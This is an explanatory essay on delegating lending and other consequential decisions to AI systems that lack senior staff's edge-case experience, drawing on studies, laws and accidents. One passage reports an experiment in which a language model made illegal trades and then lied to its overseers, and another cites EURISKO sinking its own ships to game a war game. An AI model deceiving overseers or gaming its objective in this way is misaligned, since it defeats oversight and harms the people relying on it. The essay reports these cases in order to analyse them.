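# Delegating consequential decisions to AI systems that lack the edge-case experience of senior staff

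## What is delegated, and what experience adds

Delegating decisions to artificial intelligence means letting a computer system make decisions that an employee used to make, such as whether a bank makes a loan or which applicants an employer interviews. The system may decide outright or issue a recommendation that staff seldom change. Lenders have used scoring formulas this way for decades, and many organisations now use models that learn from data or text. One objection is that senior staff, meaning employees of any rank with long experience of the same kind of decision, have dealt with unusual cases that a system may never have encountered. On this view, the system resembles a capable new hire. The strength of this objection depends on what experience adds. Lending is a useful field for studying this because lenders make the same decision thousands of times and keep long records.

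In 2014 a lender refused to refinance the mortgage on the Washington house of Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the US Federal Reserve until January of that year. He had left a government salary for lecture fees and a book contract, and one speech reportedly earned him $250,000, more than his previous year's pay. *Despite failed refi, Bernanke has plenty of mortgage options* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) quoted observers who thought a screening program had probably rejected him because he could no longer show two years of stable income from one source. The two-year rule came from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-run companies that buy mortgages from lenders, but Bernanke's loan was too large for either of them to buy.

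A new bank officer given this file would know the two-year rule and apply it correctly. An officer with twenty years in the job would also know that the rule stands in for the borrower's ability to repay, and would have had customers who failed it and paid anyway. She would know which other documents would settle the question and which lenders keep such loans on their own books. Jeff Lazerson, a California mortgage broker, told the Los Angeles Times that he had got many loans through by counting a borrower's savings and retirement accounts as income. Banc of California ran a similar programme but required at least 30% equity in the house. Applying that exception takes judgement too, because Bernanke's equity depends on the valuation used. Against his original loan of $672,000, an online estimate of $968,486 gives him about 31%, and the city's assessment of $815,000 gives him about 18%.

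The file is only an illustration, and the lenders who called Bernanke a good risk had loans of this kind to sell. It is also unclear how much the computer was to blame. The Irish Times' *Things are really bad when Ben Bernanke can’t get a mortgage*, a reprinted New York Times article, argued that automation had left individual lenders less room for sensible judgement. But people wrote the two-year rule, and a cautious junior officer would have enforced it just as strictly.

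Long-serving staff also remember bad years. *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior* (Berger and Udell, 2002) describes what loan officers learn when many of a bank's loans fail: which features of a firm went with risk, which contract terms limited the losses, and which kinds of monitoring caught trouble early. Officers hired afterwards lack this experience. The paper's data from US banks over 1980–2000 fit the idea that lending standards loosen as more time passes since a bank's last bust. However, the study measured only the years since each bank's last bust, not the skill of individual officers.

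### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one with a serious effect on someone's health, money, work, liberty or safety, or on an organisation's survival. Refusing a mortgage is an example. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives the term a narrower legal meaning, applying it to decisions that affect a consumer's access to, eligibility for or terms in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. Because the bill covers only decisions about consumers, including employees and job applicants, a bank's choice to put half its money into one industry does not count, even if it could ruin the bank. The act also exempts fraud-prevention technology, although a wrongly frozen account can do a customer real harm.

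Nobody yet knows when enforcement of the new law will begin. Colorado's governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a 2024 act that never took effect, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). The state adopted detailed rules in November 2026, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* reports that they expressly cover both activities. The AI company xAI is challenging the act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on a motion by xAI to block it, which xAI might not file.

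### Three degrees of delegation

The lightest degree of delegation is advice, where a person makes the decision and the system's output is one thing they consider. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a field experiment on roughly this arrangement with 428 lenders, who used a machine-generated credit model as a major input.

In the middle degree, the system's answer stands by default, but staff may override it. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes a bank where a scorecard gave each business loan a preliminary risk rating and a manager then assigned the final one. The managers changed the ratings substantially, partly to make up for the scorecard's crude treatment of different industries and partly, it seems, out of personal habit.

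Under full automation, no person reviews the case before the decision takes effect. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting earned 10.2% more profit per loan than human underwriting, with 6.8% fewer defaults. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the human underwriters did worse on risky and complicated ones, the opposite of what one would expect from the new-hire comparison. The result may not apply to edge cases, because a complicated loan is not necessarily an unusual one. The gap was also widest where underwriters' interests were most likely to differ from the lender's, so some of it probably reflects motive rather than knowledge.

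These degrees are less distinct in practice than on paper, because advice becomes a default as soon as staff stop questioning it. The organisation has then delegated the decision, whatever its procedures state. How managers present a tool can matter a good deal here. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu, an information-systems researcher, in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically than when encouraged to accept them.

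Colorado's legislators seem to have had the same slippage in mind. Their act covers any output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects its outcome. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) notes that having a person check every output does not exempt an organisation. When a consumer obtains a human review, the reviewer must be someone who "does not default to the system output". National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* explains that an interim draft of the rules went further, presuming that a score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it.

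It is reasonable for the law to presume that staff who rarely override a system are not really checking it, but the override rate would be a misleading measure of how well they check. People who check every file will still agree with a good system nearly all the time. If the system is wrong on 30 of 1,000 files, staff who approve everything override 0% of its answers, while staff who catch every error and make none of their own override 3%. These overall rates are almost the same, and the difference between the two groups would show only in the 30 files the system got wrong.

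A system can also refer a case to a person instead of deciding it. Many referral schemes depend on the system's stated confidence, and so on its calibration, the match between how confident it is and how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. But calibration is an average, so if one file in a thousand is unusual, a system can be badly overconfident on every unusual file and still look almost perfectly calibrated overall.

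### Three kinds of edge case

An edge case is one unusual enough that the normal rule or pattern gives the wrong answer. Much of the disagreement about AI and experience comes from treating all edge cases alike, but the important difference between them is which people or AI systems could have learned about them beforehand.

Bernanke's application is a recorded rare case, one that seldom occurs but appears in texts or data that a model can learn from. Lenders had already designed loan programmes for people with large savings and irregular income. A new officer who had read the right manual could have handled the file, and so could a system with access to that manual.

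An unrecorded case is one that some staff know how to handle but nobody has written down. Suppose a boatyard has never defaulted but pays late every spring because its biggest customer settles its bills in May. The bank's data show the late payments, but only the officer who has handled the account for years knows the reason. Berger and Udell use the term "soft" information for such knowledge, which can concern a manager's character or a firm's dealings with its suppliers. They think it matters most for small businesses whose accounts reveal little.

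Some evidence suggests that soft information is worth money. Liu studied more than 30,000 contracts at a Chinese small-business lender whose officers could gather soft information themselves, beyond the demographic and accounting data they were given. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, examined another small-business lender, where officers decided on applications after receiving an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond that recommendation when the decision drew on more soft information. Soft information is a slightly broader category than unrecorded cases, since an officer can gather it about an ordinary borrower. It also becomes recorded once someone types it into the file.

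Senior staff may overestimate how much of their judgement is unrecorded. In *Managers versus Machines*, fairly simple learning algorithms reproduced the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy, relying mainly on financial variables already in the data. That figure is weak evidence about edge cases, though. If one loan in a hundred is an edge case, an algorithm can get every edge case wrong and still score 99%. The figure also measures only agreement with the managers, not whether their choices were correct.

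An unprecedented case is one that appears in neither the staff's experience nor the data. Restaurant loans in the spring of 2020 come close, because governments had closed the dining rooms of almost every restaurant borrower at once, and neither bankers nor their databases had a record of anything much like it. Long experience may still help a banker reason about such a case, but she has no earlier example to recall.

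A case can move from one of these kinds to another. The boatyard becomes a recorded case when the officer writes a note that the system can read, and the closures of 2020 are now among the better documented events in lending. But the record of an unusual case may omit the fact that made it unusual. Bernanke's application, for example, presumably had a field for the date he started his current work but nowhere to note that he had run the central bank.

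### How a model and a person come by experience

A model gets most of its "experience" from training, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit a large number of past examples reasonably well. A credit model's examples are past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, while a language model's are mostly text, which may include banking manuals, court judgments and bankers' memoirs.

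The training distribution is the range and frequency of cases in those examples. If 95 of every 100 past applicants drew a salary, the model has learned mainly about salaried people. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and those it is now given. Sometimes only the proportions change, as when a bank starts advertising to freelancers and their share of applications goes from 5% to 30%. Sometimes new kinds of cases appear that the data never contained. The economic cycle also causes shifts in lending. Berger and Udell note that loan losses stay very low through most of an expansion and then climb steeply in the downturn. Five good years of data therefore contain few failures to learn from, and a loan officer hired at the start of those years has the same gap in experience.

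A model can also draw on material from outside its training. With retrieval, the system searches a set of documents when a case comes in, and the model reads the passages it finds. A bank can add its lending manual this way in an afternoon, but the manual helps only if the search finds the right page, which is less likely for an unusual file because the file may not share any words with that page. Stored memory works similarly, except that the documents are notes the system saved from earlier cases. Retrieval and stored memory need not change the model's parameters. If someone deletes the notes, the system loses what it learned from those cases.

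A person's experience begins with her own cases, but she learns little from a case until she finds out how it ended. In lending that can take years, and by then the officer who approved the loan may have a different job. People also learn from near misses, and here they may have an advantage over AI systems. If a borrower almost goes out of business, skips two payments and then recovers, the loan may be recorded simply as one that performed, but the officer who spent a month on the phone with him remembers how close he came to failing. She also hears about unusual cases from her colleagues, though their stories are probably embellished.

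### The exposure sum

Senior staff, junior staff and models can differ widely in how many examples of a rare case they have seen. Suppose an officer makes 2,000 decisions a year and one kind of case occurs once in 10,000 decisions. In twenty years she makes 40,000 decisions and can expect to meet such a case 4 times. Her chance of meeting at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^40,000, or about 98%. A colleague with two years in the job has made 4,000 decisions, so his expected number is 0.4 and his chance of having met at least one is 33%. A model trained on ten million records has about 1,000 examples if such cases were recorded, and none if they were not.

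The table repeats the sum for other frequencies. The percentages are the chance of at least one meeting.

| The case occurs once in | Officer, 2 years | Officer, 20 years | Model, if recorded | Model, if unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 (98%) | 40 (over 99%) | 10,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.4 (33%) | 4 (98%) | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 (4%) | 0.4 (33%) | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 (0.4%) | 0.04 (4%) | 10 | 0 |

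Long service makes the most difference for cases within a fairly narrow range of rarity. A junior officer has very likely already met the kind of case that turns up once in 1,000 decisions, and even a senior officer has almost certainly not met the kind that turns up once in a million. The gap between them is widest for cases that turn up about once in 16,000 decisions, where the senior officer has roughly a 92% chance of having met one and the junior officer roughly 23%.

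Edge cases can add up even when each kind is rare. Suppose there are 500 kinds, each occurring in one file in 10,000. Together they make up 5% of the work, or 100 files a year. Of the 100 edge cases that reach the junior officer in his third year, about 67 will be of kinds he did not meet in his first two. For his senior colleague in her twenty-first year, about 2 will be of kinds she has not met before.

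The model has 250 examples of recorded cases for every one the senior officer has met, so comparing it to a new hire wrongly implies that it has fewer examples than the officer. When cases are unrecorded, the model is worse off than a new hire, who can at least ask a colleague.

The calculation assumes that odd cases arrive independently and at a steady rate, but the ones that matter most to a bank often do not. Bank Director's *A Short Leash on Risk* looked back on a wave of bad loans and put the previous serious wave nearly 20 years earlier, not counting a mild recession in 2001. An officer who joined just after a bust could serve almost two decades without seeing another, then see hundreds of failures in a single year. Twenty years of service may therefore include two busts or none, depending on the starting date.

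It also counts encounters with such cases, whether or not anything was learned from them. Four cases may be enough for a person who learned how each one ended, while a thousand may be too few for a model if they are mixed in with ten million others and errors on them barely affect its average score in training. Refused loans also have no repayment history to learn from. If a bank has always turned away people with Bernanke's kind of income, a model trained on a thousand such files will learn only that the bank refuses them. The bank's own officers will have learned no more than that, unless one of them used to work for a lender that approved such applicants.

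## The argument that automation moves responsibility away from experienced staff

The objection to delegation combines five claims:

1. Edge cases account for much of the harm that bad decisions cause.
2. Senior staff handle edge cases better than newcomers do.
3. An AI system handles edge cases about as well as a newcomer.
4. Delegation removes the senior person from the decision.
5. Harm therefore rises, and nobody competent answers for it.

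The four claims above don't fully support the conclusion. A system that handles edge cases badly may still reduce total harm if it handles routine cases well enough. And even if senior staff no longer take part in individual decisions, someone else may be able to answer for those decisions, such as the system's designer or the manager who bought it.

### Evidence that would test each claim

To measure how much harm edge cases cause, a lender would have to mark files as unusual before learning how the loans turned out, and then add up the losses. Marking them afterwards would bias the result, because almost any failed loan looks unusual once someone has searched the file for the reason. Elish (2019) writes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that most accidents are edge cases, but she is discussing aircraft. Engineers have already removed most of the ordinary causes of aircraft failure, while nobody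 has done the same for mortgage decisions.

Financial crises offer some support for this argument. Daníelsson, Macrae and Uthemann (2019), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, compare two shocks. On 19 October 1987 share prices fell about 23% and US investors lost roughly $600 billion, with almost no effect on the rest of the economy. In 2008 the financial system nearly collapsed over subprime mortgages, on which losses could hardly have exceeded $250 billion. The paper attributes the difference to surprise, because banks had prepared for falling share prices but not for subprime losses. Surprise is probably only part of the explanation, since banks had also borrowed heavily to buy mortgage securities.

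Whether senior staff do better is in principle easier to test. Researchers can give the same edge cases to people with two years' service and people with twenty, and score their answers against what happened. Scoring against what senior staff agree is correct would favour them by definition. There are historical examples on both sides. Daníelsson and colleagues credit Europe's financial authorities with drawing on experience from other fields to handle the panic of 1914, which had no precedent. They also describe US Federal Reserve officials in the 1930s, who were not novices, worrying about inflation while banks failed.

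To test the comparison with newcomers, researchers need to add the system to the same trial, as some have done. They also need to report results separately for recorded rare cases, unrecorded cases and unprecedented cases, because a single average would hide important differences between them.

Testing the claim that automation removes senior staff from decisions requires a record of who decided unusual files before the system was introduced. In many offices, a junior officer decides most files and passes the unusual ones to a senior officer. If a system takes over the junior officer's work and still passes those files up, the senior officer still decides them. Testing the argument's conclusion requires evidence on harm from all decisions, not just the unusual ones, and evidence on answerability from real errors, showing who had to explain them, who faced the consequences, and whether those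 people could have prevented them.

### How far the system resembles a new hire

Employers can manage AI systems in many of the ways they manage staff. A bank can cap the size of loan that a system may approve, have an employee check one file in twenty and keep the system on probation for six months, as it can with a new loan officer. The comparison is a useful reminder to do so.

Daníelsson and colleagues think the comparison already fails at the job interview. A government hiring someone to look after financial stability can ask how she would react to hypothetical situations and have her explain her reasoning. In 2019 they held that nobody could do this with AI. That claim is now too strong, because anyone can put a hypothetical to a language model and get a reasoned reply. In his lecture slides *AI and financial stability* (2025), Daníelsson makes the narrower complaint that a system's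 explanations of its own decisions are partial and often misleading. But a bank doesn't have to rely on the explanations. It can record the system's decisions on a thousand invented files, far more than a job applicant would accept, and this test misses only circumstances that nobody at the bank thinks to invent.

New hires also learn what their instructions left out. Daníelsson and colleagues describe a manager who tells a system to minimise some cost f(x) when she really cares about f(x) + z, because she either forgot z or found it too complicated to spell out. The system may reduce f(x) by making z much worse. A person given the same instruction usually notices at some point that z matters and adjusts. Their example is EURISKO, a program that won a naval war game in 1981 by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre faster. For a lender, f(x) might be the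 default rate and z the goodwill of seasonal businesses like the boatyard. How often current systems make this mistake is an empirical question, and one example from 1981 is not enough evidence to settle it.

The system may have learned from far more recorded cases than any new loan officer, so comparing the two understates its breadth of knowledge. That advantage shrinks as cases become more extreme. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, point out that a typical OECD country has a systemic crisis in only one year out of 43. Each crisis also differs in its details from the last, partly because regulators have by then closed off the earlier route. And no dataset shows how banks will behave in the next crisis, because the banks themselves do not yet know. These problems limit what the system can learn from past cases, but they limit human experience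 too, so they do not show that a senior banker knows more.

Comparing the system to a new officer understates the risk of using one model at many branches, because the branches will all make the same mistakes, whereas different officers would make different ones. Suppose a new kind of edge case suddenly produces 500 files, 50 at each of ten branches, and any decision-maker has a 60% chance of understanding it. If ten officers judge separately and each treats her own 50 files alike, the expected number of wrong decisions is 200, and the chance that all 500 are wrong is 0.4^10, or about 1 in 10,000. If one model decides all the files, the expected number is still 200, but the chance that all 500 are wrong is 40%.

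The problem could extend beyond a single bank. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect most institutions to buy their models from a handful of vendors, because few can afford to build their own. Competing banks would then tend to misjudge the same borrowers. However, real officers are less independent than those in the calculation, because they follow the same manual and learn from the same colleagues. Many lenders turned away borrowers like Bernanke under the two-year income rule without using AI. A shared error in a model is also easier to fix once found, because the developer can correct every copy at once.

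A colleague will correct a new officer who misjudges the boatyard, and the officer will not repeat the mistake. A model whose parameters stay fixed between updates will keep making it unless someone retrains the model or adds a note that it can retrieve. The model can therefore remain as inexperienced as a new hire for as long as the bank uses it. Some systems keep learning from their cases, but their developers cannot be sure how they will behave in a year's time. Daníelsson warns that automation can erode junior risk roles and so weaken later oversight, because people who never hold the junior job do not become experienced.

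Sanctions also work differently on AI. An officer who breaks the rules can lose her bonus or job, and can go to prison if she commits fraud. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that such rewards and punishments are ineffective with AI. They cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which a language model was told to comply with securities law and maximise profit. Given private information, it made illegal trades and then gave its human overseers a false account of them. Developers can change a system's behaviour by retraining it, but a bank loses the deterrent effect of an officer worrying about files no one has checked. However, an officer afraid of blame will refuse unusual applicants to be safe, and her personal incentives may differ from her employer's, as the underwriters' probably did in the car-lending experiment.

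### Ten thousand cases

An example with invented numbers helps show when harm would rise. An office decides 10,000 cases, of which 1% are edge cases. A model is right on 99% of routine cases and 60% of edge cases, while a senior officer is right on 97% of routine cases and 85% of edge cases.

| | Number of cases | Model's errors | Senior officer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,900 | 99 | 297 |
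| Edge | 100 | 40 | 15 |
| All | 10,000 | 139 | 312 |

The model makes fewer than half as many errors as the senior officer, but it may still do more harm. If an edge-case error does k times as much harm as a routine one, the model's total harm is 99 + 40k and the senior officer's is 297 + 15k. These totals are equal when k = 7.92, so the senior officer does less harm once an edge-case error is more than about 8 times as harmful as a routine one. If it is 20 times as harmful, the totals are 899 for the model and 597 for the senior officer.

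A ratio of 8 is quite possible in lending. Turning away a sound borrower who wants a small loan may cost the bank $1,000 in lost profit, while a large loan to a business that fails can easily cost a hundred times that. But many edge-case errors cost little. The lender that refused Bernanke lost one customer, and he could go to other lenders.

The break-even point moves a great deal with the assumptions. If e is the share of edge cases, a is the model's lead on routine cases and b is the senior officer's lead on edge cases, then

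k = ((1 − e) / e) × (a / b).

With e at 1%, a at 2 percentage points and b at 25, the break-even ratio is 7.92, as above. It falls to about 1.5 if 5% of cases are edge cases, and rises to about 80 if only one in a thousand is. If the model improves to 75% on edge cases, the ratio is about 20, and if it reaches 85%, the senior officer has no advantage whatever the ratio. An office would need all these quantities to make an informed choice, and the share of edge cases is especially hard to measure because staff recognise many of them only after something has gone wrong.

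The sum also assumes that a senior officer would otherwise decide every case. Suppose the model instead replaces a newcomer who gets 95% of routine cases and 60% of edge cases right. He makes 495 routine errors and 40 edge-case errors, so the model does less harm than he does whatever the value of k. This weakens the objection, because a system could resemble a newcomer on edge cases, as the objection claims, and still improve on the staff who actually decide the cases. The office might do better still by having the system refer unusual files to the senior officer, provided the system can recognise them.

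### Promotion on the strength of easy work

Suppose the office judges the model and the senior officer by their overall records. The model is right on 98.6% of cases and the officer on 96.9%, so the model gets the next, harder job. Danielsson and Uthemann describe this as an AI version of the Peter principle, which the educator Laurence Peter popularised in 1969. It holds that organisations promote people who do well in their present jobs until they reach a job they do badly. In Danielsson and Uthemann's account, a firm first gives AI simple, repetitive and non-critical tasks, which suit it. Good results build trust, so managers give it harder tasks one at a time until the work exceeds its abilities. The most important decisions in finance are about crises, for which there is the least data, so the system is least reliable for those decisions.

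Daníelsson and colleagues argued in 2019 that the longer a system runs a function successfully, the less its human operators understand what it is doing and the more they have to take on trust. In their view, the chance of a catastrophe when an unforeseen case arrives therefore rises with that trust.

A trial period might not catch the problem. In a trial of 500 files, the office in the example can expect about 5 edge cases. The senior officer would be expected to get about 4 of them right, and a model that is right on 60% of edge cases has roughly a one-in-three chance of doing at least that well. To tell the two apart, the office would have to collect edge cases deliberately.

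Daníelsson doubts that managers can credibly promise to stop automating in time. He argues that firms will extend the system's use as long as it saves money, even if their senior decision-makers say they will never use AI for some task or will always keep a human involved. Competition is a reason to think so, although banks sometimes turn down profitable technology when a regulator objects.

This account of promotion rests on reasoning about incentives, and none of these works measures how often organisations give an AI system work beyond its competence. The account also concerns regulators who protect a whole financial system. Daníelsson and colleagues expect AI to do well at the day-to-day supervision of banks, where similar events recur and a failure does limited damage. Decisions about individual loans or job applicants look more like that routine supervision than like a financial crisis.

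Software differs from Peter's employees in two ways that weaken the analogy. Developers replace models with better ones, so a system that is inadequate this year may be adequate next year, though it will still misjudge people in the meantime. An organisation can also reduce a system's role without humiliating anyone, but this will be difficult if the staff who used to do the work have left.

### From caseworkers to system designers

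Delegation moves discretion to the people who design the system. They decide in advance, for everyone, what happens to applicants with odd incomes or missing papers. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced this change through two Dutch public agencies. They began with officials who deal with citizens directly and have real latitude in applying the rules, whom the political scientist Michael Lipsky had called street-level bureaucrats.

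The officials who awarded Dutch student grants once had a great deal of discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s and at first only stored information and printed decisions. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided applications by itself, and a person looked at a case only if the student formally objected.

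Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990 a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider why someone had been speeding. Afterwards cameras recorded the offence and a central agency's computers issued a fixed fine. A prosecutor might previously have reduced the fine for a driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing, but under the new system the law did not permit this and the agency had no means of doing it. The redesign therefore left out an edge case that officials had known how to handle.

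In both agencies the discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who had to decide what vague legal terms meant in order to program them. They could make mistakes, and Bovens and Zouridis mention that an administrative court rejected the interpretation of the travel-expense rules built into the student-grant system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, is a much larger example. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every case, rather than just one caseworker's, until someone notices.

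Officials sometimes used their old discretion badly. They gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson on comparable agencies, in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors arose when the system covered a case only partly and civil servants relied on it too heavily. This fits the objection, since partly covered cases are where an organisation most needs its staff to think for themselves.

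The study covers only two agencies, both of which applied detailed rules to thousands of similar cases. Bovens and Zouridis leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. New laws, as well as computers, contributed to the changes in both agencies. Still, the study shows in detail how experienced people can drop out of decisions without anyone choosing to remove them. It also describes a weak safeguard. If staff review a case only after an objection, they miss the unusual cases of people who did not know they could object.

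### Who answers for the decision

The Dutch designers wrote rules that a court could read and reject, but no person writes the rules of a model that learns from data. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that this can leave nobody who deserves the blame for a mistake. On his account, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. This gives sensible answers for ordinary machines. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the owner is responsible, and if it explodes, the manufacturer is.

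Machines that learn while in use break this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's operator could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias adds that such errors are unavoidable, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

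Matthias also discusses a program that identifies lung cancer cells in microscope images, meant for places without an experienced senior pathologist, such as poor rural areas. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely and accepted more false alarms in exchange. This raises the question of who is responsible when a healthy patient is frightened by a false diagnosis. Having an expert check every result would answer it, but Matthias points out that a clinic with an expert would not need the program. The example also weakens the objection, because delegation here removes no senior person from the decision. Without the program, the patient would see a less experienced doctor or get no diagnosis.

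*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that using autonomous systems does not necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that a gap need not be a problem where it exists. One reason to doubt the gap is that control over risk matters too, not just control over a single output. A manager who knows that a system is right on only 60% of edge cases, and puts it in charge of them anyway, has controlled the risk even if she could not foresee the particular mistake. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a product without proper warnings. His argument is also strongest for systems that keep changing after release. A model with fixed parameters may be just as hard to interpret, but its developer can test the exact version that customers will use.

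In practice, people usually find someone to blame. Elish argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. She calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the person's expense.

Her main cases come from nuclear power and aviation. During the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators. Operators wrongly concluded there was too much water and switched off pumps that would have helped. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

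Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, killing all 228 people aboard. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the plane in the hands of two fairly junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. They held the nose up when they should have lowered it, and the plane hit the sea a little over four minutes later. American headlines focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew of the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

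Elish found the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The software failed to recognise the woman, and the car's built-in safety features, which might have braked in time, were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

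These cases illustrate a pattern but don't show how common it is. Elish chose famous accidents, and she gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. The manufacturer got the blame, partly because the public didn't hear about the accidents until nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had already established who was at fault. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall. Office decisions seldom lead to anything like a crash. A wrongly refused loan makes no headlines, and the applicant may never learn that there was an error to blame anyone for.

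If she is right, the objection needs a small correction. Someone usually does answer for the decision, but it may be the clerk who clicked "approve" without the experience to spot the problem or the authority to change the system. Senior staff can end up in the same position if their employer has them sign off several hundred files a day.

### Laws that require a competent person

Some legislators have responded by requiring qualified human oversight. The EU's AI Act does so for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness or rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires developers to build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and decide to disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stay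 aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The EU has postponed Article 26's duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, has the same wording for this paragraph, so the postponement did not weaken the requirement.

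The EU AI Act does not equate competence with long experience or require a person to decide each case. Employers may interpret it loosely. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that firms asked about human oversight tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that this is enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A reviewer who has to clear 400 files by five o'clock will rely on the system however well she understands automation bias.

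Even a competent, unhurried reviewer can make decisions worse. If the senior officer in the 10,000-case example replaced the model's answer whenever she disagreed with it, the final decisions would be her own, with 312 errors instead of the model's 139. Her decisions would do less harm than the model's only if edge-case errors were serious enough. For her review to help however serious those errors are, she must be able to tell which disagreements are worth acting on.

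California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further but covers a narrower field. It applies to health plans and disability insurers that use AI or other software to review whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and the software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

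The statute comes much closer than the EU rule to requiring the right kind of experience, since a dermatologist's licence would not by itself qualify her to rule on heart surgery. It also makes clear who is making the decision. But a physician with a licence and relevant competence may never have seen the patient's rare condition, and the statute sets no minimum time for considering a case. A physician who agrees with the software after a few seconds' thought could formally comply, and she would be accountable for the refusal.

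## Studies of human experience: when it improves judgement and how it is lost

Legislators who require a competent human reviewer assume that experienced people judge unusual cases better. Researchers have seldom tested that assumption directly, although one team compared physicians of four grades on rare blood diseases. Most studies compare professionals with formulas, or older professionals with younger ones, on whatever cases came up, few of which are edge cases. These studies still show what people need in order to learn from experience.

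### The broken leg

The best-known case for human discretion comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* mostly favoured formulas. He imagined a formula that uses facts such as a professor's age and academic field to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. No sensible person would still rely on the formula after learning from the professor's doctor that he had just broken his leg.

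This is an edge case because the usual pattern gives the wrong answer. The formula's builder could add a variable for broken legs, but her data would contain too few of them to estimate the effect, and she would still have left out other mishaps, such as food poisoning and burst pipes. The doctor doesn't need data on cinema-goers with broken legs, because he knows what a broken leg does to people. He could reason the same way about a mishap that nobody had seen before.

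The example shows little about seniority, though. The doctor beats the formula because he has a fact that it lacks. A medical student with the same fact would make the same prediction, and a language model given the doctor's note very probably would too. Long service matters only when someone needs it to find the fact or to see why it is important. For example, a new officer would see the dates of the boatyard's late payments each spring but not know how to interpret them.

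Meehl also warned that people see broken-leg exceptions too often. In *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions, so more of their changes were wrong than right. A real broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. An applicant's evasive manner can feel just as decisive to the interviewer, even though it is hard to verify and leaves the question open.

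An observer who may reverse a formula's predictions has little room for error, as an invented example shows. Suppose the formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. Ten are true broken legs, on which it is always wrong, and it is right on 90% of the other 990. The observer catches 8 of the 10 broken legs, but she also thinks she sees one in 5% of the ordinary cases, or about 50. Reversing those predictions spoils about 45 right answers and corrects about 5 wrong ones. Even counting the 8 broken legs she caught, her changes add about 32 errors overall.

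To break even, she must see false broken legs in no more than about 1% of ordinary cases. If an error on a true broken leg did 8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, she would break even at a rate of about 8%. The value of her discretion therefore depends at least as much on avoiding false broken legs as on spotting true ones, and the same is true of judges who override risk scores.

### People against formulas

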